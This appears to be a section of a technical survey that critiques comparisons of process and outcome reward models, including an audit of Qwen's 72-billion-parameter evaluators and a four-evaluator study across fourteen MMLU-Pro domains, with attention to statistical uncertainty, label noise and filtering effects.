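### Why one training run is not enough

The paired test shows how certain we can be that one finished model beats another. This is enough for choosing which model to deploy, because the team will use those exact models. To claim that one type of supervision is better, we also need to account for variation between training runs, since retraining on the same labels would produce a slightly different evaluator.

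Suppose each evaluator's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two models with identical supervision would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even with unlimited test problems. Adding this variation to the paired example raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.1 points and widens the interval to between −1.2 and 7.2. Training each evaluator five times would reduce the standard error to about 1.7.

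A simple check is to train one evaluator twice on the same data and compare the copies as if they were different methods. If the two copies differ by 2 points, a 3-point lead for a new kind of label isn't convincing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples of the same model. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that sampling alone can make one model's scores differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

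Retraining a 72-billion-parameter evaluator five times may cost too much. A team could instead repeat the comparison with a smaller backbone and use the spread in results as a rough guide, although larger models may vary by a different amount.

### How many tests produce false winners

Suppose two evaluators are equally good, and a researcher compares them on seven benchmarks with three aggregation rules. That gives 21 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a significant difference. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false winner would be

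$$1-0.95^{21}\approx66\%.$$

The actual probability is lower because the three rules use the same step scores, but it is still well above 5%. Reporting only the best combination then makes a chance result look like a real effect.

The best protection is to choose one main benchmark, one value of N and one rule for each evaluator before the test, and to report everything else as secondary. Researchers who want to draw conclusions from all 21 comparisons need a stricter standard. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 21 to give 0.24%.

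Comparing more evaluators has the same effect, since six evaluators form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six language models on 1,497 shared questions in 14 subjects. Claims that one model outperformed another held up only when the analysis paired the results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

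### An audit form for published claims

An auditor can fill in this form for each evaluator and then mark which entries match.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether the claim concerns finished models, a budget or the detail of the labels |
| Solutions | The problems, the generator, the number of solutions and how the developers chose them |
| Labeller | Who or what produced the labels, and what counts as correct |
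| Filtering | Which examples the developers discarded, and why |
| Backbone | The exact starting parameters, including any earlier reward training |
| Tuning | The number of settings tried, and the problems on which the developers compared them |
| Cost | Annotator hours, tokens and model sizes, including discarded work |
| Tests | The problems, candidates, baselines and computation per solution |
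| Scoring rule | How step scores become a solution score, and the cut-off for an error |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals, number of training runs and number of comparisons |

A claim with a missing entry can still be true, but it may apply only to the finished models. For example, if the evaluators differ in both labeller and backbone, a paired interval can show that one is better but not why.

### Auditing the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter models

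Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared their largest PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with their earlier ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. Over seven benchmarks, the PRM averaged 69.3% on best-of-8 and the ORM averaged 68.9%. First-error F1 was 78.3 for the PRM and 38.9 for the ORM. The two models have the same number of parameters, so this looks like a nearly controlled comparison of process and outcome labels.

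Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the ORM's training in an earlier report, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. They collected 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems with six solutions each, about 3.7 million solutions in all. They labelled each solution by checking its final answer, and dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. They then trained the ORM to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. With $k$ correct solutions out of six, the loss averages over all $k(6-k)$ pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution.

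| Item | ORM | PRM | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Performance of a finished model | The same | Yes |
| Solutions | 618,000 problems, six solutions each, some with Python code | About 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions each | No |
| Labeller | Final-answer check | Eight completions per step, and a 72-billion-parameter judge | No |
| Filtering | Dropped problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions | Kept solutions on which completions and judge agreed | No |
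| Backbone | Qwen2.5-Math after supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Same family and size, perhaps different parameters |
| Tuning | Number of trials not given | Several labelling choices compared on the two tests | No |
| Cost | No total given | No total given, but completions and judging add to it | No |
| Tests | Same problems and, apparently, the same candidates | The same | Yes |
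| Scoring rule | One score per solution, or per partial solution for F1 | Product of step scores, or single step scores for F1 | No |
| Uncertainty | One model, no intervals | One model, no intervals | Equally incomplete |

The larger PRM probably had the same training data as the 7-billion-parameter version, for which Xie and colleagues list 1.5 million samples.

The backbone entry omits a possible connection between the two models. Yang and colleagues used the ORM's scores as part of the reward when they trained the Instruct models with reinforcement learning. If the PRM started from the released Instruct model, as its name suggests, it had already learned indirectly from the ORM's outcome labels. But Zhang and colleagues also call the starting model "supervised fine-tuned", which leaves some doubt about which version they meant.

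The same reinforcement learning trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which wrote the candidates, to produce solutions that the ORM scores highly. Errors that the ORM misses may therefore be more common among these candidates, which could make it worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. The reward limited this risk because it was always higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one.

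Tuning may have favoured the PRM. Zhang and colleagues compared their labelling options on best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench, the same measures they report for the final models. The ORM's developers could also have used the best-of-8 benchmarks to choose between options, but not ProcessBench, which appeared after they finished their model.

The candidates, at least, seem to match exactly. The majority-vote results in the two papers are identical on all seven benchmarks, which would be very unlikely with fresh samples. The Chinese results show the same agreement, so we can combine figures from the two papers:

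| Test | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7-billion-parameter generator, product rule | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| The same, minimum rule | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| The same, last-step rule | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter generator | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| Three Chinese benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter generator | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Three Chinese benchmarks, 72-billion-parameter generator | 84.1% | 84.5% |
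| First-error F1 | 38.9 | 78.3 |

Whether the ORM or the PRM is better at selecting answers depends on the generator and the scoring rule. The ORM leads on four of the seven English benchmarks, but the PRM has the higher average because it leads by 3.4 points on Minerva Math, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems. Without that benchmark, the ORM's average would be 0.1 points above the PRM's.

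The published figures also limit how uncertain the 0.4-point gap can be. On Minerva Math, the PRM was right on 125 problems and the ORM on 116, and only 134 had a correct candidate. The ORM alone was therefore right on at most 9 problems, and the PRM alone on at most 18. Similar limits for the other six benchmarks put the standard error of the average gap at no more than about 0.5 points. The 95% interval could be as wide as −0.5 to 1.3, before allowing for differences between training runs.

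The F1 gap of 39.4 points is far too large to be explained by chance in which solutions were chosen. Even on the smallest part of ProcessBench, with 207 flawed and 193 sound solutions, the ORM's success rate on each group has a standard error of less than 4 points. But the test favors the PRM, which was trained to classify steps. The ORM was trained on complete solutions but had to score partial ones, and its ranking loss provides no natural threshold for classifying a step as wrong.

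The team could measure how much the labels contributed by applying the same-labeller design to the PRM's filtered solutions, with one 7-billion-parameter backbone and several seeds.

At most, these figures show that the finished PRM is much better at locating the first error than the finished ORM is when the ORM scores partial solutions. The selection results don't establish that either model is better at choosing among eight candidates. The figures also don't show that process labels are better than outcome labels, or that the two are equally good.

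## A worked case: four evaluators across fourteen domains

The two Qwen models came from separate projects, so little in their training matched. Lee and colleagues instead trained four evaluators under one protocol, a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, a generative ORM and a generative PRM. They trained one set for mathematics and another for fourteen subjects, including law, physics, history and health. In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, consistent with the findings of Lightman and colleagues. Across the fourteen subjects, the two discriminative evaluators performed about equally, the generative PRM did worse and the generative ORM did best.

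Lee and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that finer supervision is always better. But the training data, labels and backbones changed along with the subjects, and any of these could have affected the result.

### The two experiments

| Item | Mathematics | Fourteen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | PRM800K | 84,098 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions |
| Step labels | Human annotators | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
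| Outcome labels | Derived from the step labels | Answer key |
| Backbones | Distilled Qwen models, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Distilled Llama, 8 billion, and distilled Qwen, 14 billion; also Qwen3-8B |
| Training examples, generative ORM | 34,286 | 171,780 |
| Training examples, generative PRM | 35,666 | 94,156 |
| Checks per solution at test time | 16 | 10 |
| Main tests | Verdicts on ProcessBench; best-of-N on GSM8K and MATH | Best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, with five generators |

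The distilled backbones are small models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. The solutions and step labels for its questions come from *VersaPRM*, which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write about 16 solutions to each training question. The 70-billion-parameter judge then looked for the first bad step in each solution. It could see the correct answer and had instructions to reject any step that contradicted it.

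To train the generative evaluators, Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B write four checks of each training solution, then applied consensus filtering. They kept a check for the ORM if its Yes or No matched the outcome label, and a check for the PRM if it matched the step labels up to the first error. At test time, each generative evaluator's score is its average probability of "Yes" over the checks it writes.

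Lee and colleagues also tested the evaluators on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), and reported the same broad pattern.

### What the evaluators scored

The paper plots its mathematics results but doesn't list the values. On ProcessBench, the evaluators judged whole solutions with a threshold of 0.5, and the discriminative PRM had a higher F1 than the discriminative ORM overall. The generative evaluators did better than the discriminative ones.

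For MMLU-Pro, the paper prints the accuracies. These are the results with 16 candidates per question and the 14-billion-parameter backbone:

| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
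| Gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM scores 2.0 to 5.0 points higher than the next best evaluator with every generator. The test has 2,063 questions, so Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about one point for a difference between two evaluators. The 5.0-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of questions. It is less certain that the generative ORM improves on the others in every domain, because each domain has about 150 test questions, which gives a standard error near four points.

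In pools of 16, the generative PRM's average is level with those of the discriminative evaluators, and it beats both on solutions from Gemma and from the largest Llama. Lee and colleagues call it "not competitive", which is too harsh for pools of that size. It is weaker in small pools. With four candidates it averages 60.9%, against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM. It trails the generative ORM at every pool size.

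Moving from outcome to step supervision lowers scores by 0.2 points for the discriminative evaluators and 3.7 for the generative ones. An explanation that applies equally to all PRMs can't account for this difference, so the generative PRM must have a problem of its own.

### Do errors grow with length?

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the PRMs' results. The first is that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. An ORM gives one verdict, whatever the solution's length. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It then accepts $0.98^5$, or about 90%, of sound five-step solutions but only $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, of sound 40-step ones.

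The paper turns this into theorems about the error in the logarithm of the score. Let $f(x)$ be the true probability that solution $x$ is correct and $\hat f(x)$ the evaluator's estimate. For an ORM, split the error into its average given the solution, $\bar m$, and a random remainder, $\bar\xi$:

$$\log\hat f(x)-\log f(x)=\bar m+\bar\xi .$$

If the variance of $\bar\xi$ is at most a constant $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$ at every length, then

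$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log\hat f-\log f)^2\big]\le\tau_{\text{orm}}^2+\mathbb{E}[\bar m^2].$$

For a discriminative PRM, the theorem assumes that the solution's score is the product of its step scores, so the log-errors of the $T$ steps add up. It also needs three assumptions about these errors:

- Their variance, averaged over the steps, is at least $\sigma^2$.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$.
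- $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2k\rho$.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. The variances contribute at least $\sigma^2T$. Each step has at most $k$ later neighbours with which its error can correlate, so the covariances can take away at most $2k\rho T$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log\hat f-\log f)^2\big]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

For a generative PRM, sampling the written check adds at least $\tau^2$ to the average variance per step, and the bound becomes $(\sigma^2+\tau^2-2k\rho)T$. Another theorem shows that the growth is still linear when several checks are averaged, if the variance meets a further condition.

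If the error in each step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.22 for five steps and 0.63 for 40. An error of 0.63 makes the score wrong by a factor of about 1.9.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. The ORM theorem assumes that the variance doesn't grow with length, which is close to what it is meant to prove. A real ORM also has to read every step, and could easily make more mistakes on 40 steps than on five. The theorems also treat a PRM's score as a product, whereas in the experiments the discriminative PRM's score is its lowest step score and the generative PRM's is the probability of a final "Yes".

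A larger scoring error also doesn't necessarily make selection worse. If four of 16 candidates are sound 40-step solutions, the PRM with 2% false alarms still passes at least one of them 91% of the time. Best-of-N needs only one sound solution to pass, so length should harm it much less than it harms verdicts on single solutions.

The experiments support the length explanation for the generative PRM but only partly for the discriminative one. When Lee and colleagues grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by length, both PRMs' verdicts got considerably worse relative to the ORMs' as solutions got longer. They also correlated each evaluator's best-of-N gain over majority voting with the average solution length in each domain. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With fourteen domains, only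 the generative PRM's correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude above about 0.53.

If compounded false alarms are the discriminative PRM's main problem, averaging the step scores should help, because an average doesn't compound them the way a product does. But the average did worse than the minimum with all five generators, by 0.3 to 2.5 points at 16 candidates. This suggests that compounding isn't the main problem, but it isn't conclusive, because an average also dilutes a real error in a long solution.

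### Solutions that recover from an error

Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. A model might write 80 ÷ 8 = 12 in the bakery problem, notice the slip, change it to 10 and finish with 25. A PRM that has learned to stop at the first error would reject this solution. Lee and colleagues call such recoveries "aha" moments, and tested the evaluators on the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a correct final answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions. A larger backbone made the ORMs better and the PRMs worse.

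These solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench (521 of 3,400). Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba gave PRMs credit for finding the faulty step in these same lucky solutions, whereas here a PRM earns credit for accepting them. Since every solution in the subset counts as correct, an evaluator that output "Yes" for everything would get a perfect F1.

ProcessBench's expert annotators marked the earliest error in each solution, but not whether the solution later repaired it. Some of the 521 solutions may recover properly, and a PRM is wrong to reject those. Others reach the right answer because two mistakes cancel, so a PRM is right to reject them. The decline with a larger backbone could therefore mean that the larger PRM follows the stopping rule more rigidly, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or that it finds more of the real errors. Having people sort the 521 solutions into repaired and unrepaired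 ones would show which explanation is correct.

Memorised answers could also explain why the ORMs accept these solutions. To check this, Lee and colleagues kept each final step and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped significantly, and more so with the larger backbone, so they don't judge by the answer alone. But swapped text is much easier to notice than a repaired calculation, and the test doesn't show that ORMs can notice the repair.

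The theorems can't cover recoveries at all, because they assume that a correct last step means every earlier step was correct.

### Noisy step labels

The other explanation is that the step labels outside mathematics contain more mistakes. Human labels for law or medicine would be expensive, so the MMLU-Pro labels come from a language model. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise in mathematics, where they had human labels, by randomly flipping step labels in PRM800K. They varied both the chance of flipping each label and the share of solutions affected, and measured verdicts on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the noise, while the generative ORM and, more surprisingly, the generative PRM were robust.

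This is a fair test of ORMs against PRMs only if the flips carry over to the outcome labels. The mathematics ORMs use outcome labels derived from the step marks, so the flips would accumulate in those labels. An ORM that kept its original outcome labels would be trained without noise.

Lee and colleagues explain the generative PRM's robustness by citing evidence that random label noise can act as a mild regulariser on mathematical tasks. Consensus filtering offers a simpler explanation, if it happened after the labels were flipped. QwQ-32B's verdict would usually contradict a flipped label, so the filter would discard that check. The generative PRM would have less training data, but few of the false labels would remain in it.

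Random flips are also a poor model of a judge's mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter judge probably fails repeatedly on the same kinds of step, and an evaluator can learn a consistent mistake more easily than a random one. The judge is also instructed to mark irrelevant steps and dead ends as bad, along with false ones, so a solution that explores a dead end before reaching the right answer would get a negative step label even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly.

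As a direct test, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, but a parsing problem limited the replacement to 59.96% of the labels. With 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the discriminative PRM's score rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. With two or four candidates, the PRM did slightly worse than before. Better labels may therefore give the PRM a small lead in larger candidate pools, but the evidence is weak because the gain is only about one standard error.

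### What consensus filtering removed

QwQ-32B wrote about 336,000 checks for each generative evaluator. After filtering and balancing the Yes and No examples, 51% remained for the ORM and 28% for the PRM, so the ORM had 1.8 times as many examples. In mathematics the two training sets were almost the same size.

The filter removed long solutions most often. If a check agrees with the label on each step 95% of the time, it agrees on all five steps of a short solution 77% of the time but on all 40 steps of a long one only 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting shift in solution length with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which solutions would have to grow or shrink to turn one distribution into the other. The distance from the test set was 0.202 for the unfiltered training solutions, 0.532 after filtering for the generative ORM and 3.083 after filtering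 for the generative PRM. In engineering, where only 13.5% of the PRM's checks passed the filter, the PRM's distance was 12.735. In mathematics, however, filtering reduced the PRM's distance from 2.760 to 1.600.

The generative PRM also did worse in domains where the shift was larger (correlation −0.625) and in domains with longer solutions (−0.608). Fourteen domains are too few to separate these two effects, because a filter that removes long solutions shifts the length distribution most in domains that have many of them.

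Lee and colleagues tried two repairs: training on the new labels from Gemini, and relaxing the filter so that a check of a flawed solution no longer had to place the first error in the same step as the label did.

| Evaluator | Checks kept | Distance from test lengths | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative PRM | 28.0% | 3.083 | 64.3% |
| Generative PRM, new labels | 44.0% | 3.265 | 64.8% |
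| Generative PRM, relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.001 | 64.8% |
| Generative ORM | 51.1% | 0.532 | 70.0% |

The relaxed filter closed 42% of the difference in distance between the two generative evaluators. If the length shift explained their whole 5.8-point gap and its effect were proportional, accuracy should have risen by about 2.4 points, but it rose by only 0.6. The new labels made the shift slightly worse, yet produced the same gain. Both repairs kept many more checks, so the extra data may explain the gain.

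This is evidence against the length shift as the main cause. It also makes step labels a less likely cause, because the PRM still trailed by 5.2 points when the relaxed filter no longer required agreement about the location of the error. The remaining possible causes are the form of the checks and the way the PRM learned to write them.

One such possible cause is a difference between the training and test inputs. During training, the generative PRM saw each flawed solution only up to the first faulty step, but at test time it saw complete solutions. Most flawed solutions in the training data therefore stopped before a final answer, and the PRM could have learned to treat a missing answer as a sign of error. That sign would be absent from the complete solutions in the test. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but retraining on the full text would be an easy way to find out. Lee and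 colleagues took this design from *Process Reward Models That Think*, so a problem with it would affect more than one study.

### Why mathematics gave a different answer

In mathematics, the ORM and PRM share a labeller, which makes that comparison cleaner than the multi-domain one. But they also share the solutions in PRM800K, most of which are wrong. This imbalance may partly explain why the discriminative ORM lost. Lee and colleagues balanced the Yes and No examples for the generative evaluators, which should have protected the generative ORM from it.

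The MMLU-Pro solutions are ordinary samples, so this handicap disappears in the fourteen domains. The labels also differ there, because the ORM is trained on free, exact labels for the final answer, while the PRM is trained on a model's estimate of whether each step is correct. The multiple-choice format further favours the ORM, since a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right option by chance, and best-of-N accuracy counts it as correct.

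The tie between the discriminative evaluators is therefore useful to a team that has an answer key and wants to select answers, because paying for this judge's step labels would not have improved its selections on average. The tie isn't evidence that step labels in general add no useful information outside mathematics. Even these labels might help an evaluator locate mistakes, which best-of-N accuracy doesn't measure. To test whether the subject or the pipeline removed the PRM's lead, a researcher could build a mathematics training set in the same way as the MMLU-Pro one, with ordinary samples, a judge model and an answer key. If the lead vanished there too, the subject would not be the cause of its disappearance.

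The generative and discriminative ORMs use the same outcome labels, so finer supervision doesn't explain the generative ORM's lead. The generative ORM also trains on checks written by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, and uses far more compute at test time. The best-of-N tables don't include QwQ-32B itself, so they don't show how much of its ability the smaller model acquired.

Tuning is a less likely explanation. All four evaluators use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the backbone unchanged. The settings differ between the discriminative and generative evaluators because the discriminative ones did about 2% worse with the generative settings in early trials. Lee and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of added parameters for both PRMs. The best settings improved the discriminative PRM by 0.5 points and the generative one by 0.3.

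### What the generative ORM costs

Each generative evaluator writes ten checks of every MMLU-Pro candidate, or 160 checks for a pool of 16. A 14-billion-parameter discriminative evaluator uses roughly 1.75 times as much computation to score a solution as the 8-billion-parameter generator uses to write it. A generative evaluator of the same size uses roughly 35 times as much, assuming that each check is twice as long as a solution and not counting the text the evaluator reads.

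| Evaluator | Candidates | Estimated cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 16 | 44 | 64.9% |
| Generative ORM | 4 | 144 | 63.8% |
| Generative ORM | 8 | 288 | 67.6% |
| Generative ORM | 16 | 576 | 70.0% |

On these assumptions, the generative ORM with four candidates uses about three times as much computation as the discriminative ORM with 16 and scores lower. With the computation used in the bottom row, the discriminative ORM could judge about 209 candidates, but it would take an experiment to find out whether that would close the gap. Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative evaluators when computation or response time is tight, and generative ones when training data are scarce, because training on a single domain hurt the generative evaluators only modestly but the discriminative ones badly.

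### Evidence from 2026

As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the study by Lee and colleagues, but newer work bears on several of the limits they acknowledge. Lee and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, trained with LoRA instead of updating all the parameters, and gave the evaluators no tools. They also left out reinforcement learning, arguing that few people train evaluators that way and that it would introduce more confounders.

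Fan and colleagues have since tested a pairing that the four-way comparison lacks, a generative verifier that writes step verdicts but learns only from outcome labels. It improved at finding errors with backbones from several model families, which suggests that writing step verdicts isn't in itself a handicap. They also found that an untrained four-billion-parameter reasoning model, prompted to judge solutions, averaged 72.8% in selection, ahead of two trained PRMs at 69.2% and 68.8%. Any future version of the comparison should include an untrained judge as a baseline.

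The model in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows for later steps that repair an error, while Xie and colleagues make sure that the flawed step still gets a negative label. An evaluator for long, self-correcting solutions needs to learn both that the step was wrong and that the finished solution is sound.

*ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a multi-domain PRM to judge whether reasoning is coherent in context, whereas earlier PRMs had to verify knowledge specific to each domain. This is another reason not to treat one set of judge labels as representative of step supervision outside mathematics.

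Much of the remaining work would take little effort because Lee and colleagues released their training sets, their models and the score of every MMLU-Pro candidate. Another team could use the scores to compute paired intervals for each domain without training anything, and could use the training sets to retrain the generative PRM on complete solutions.
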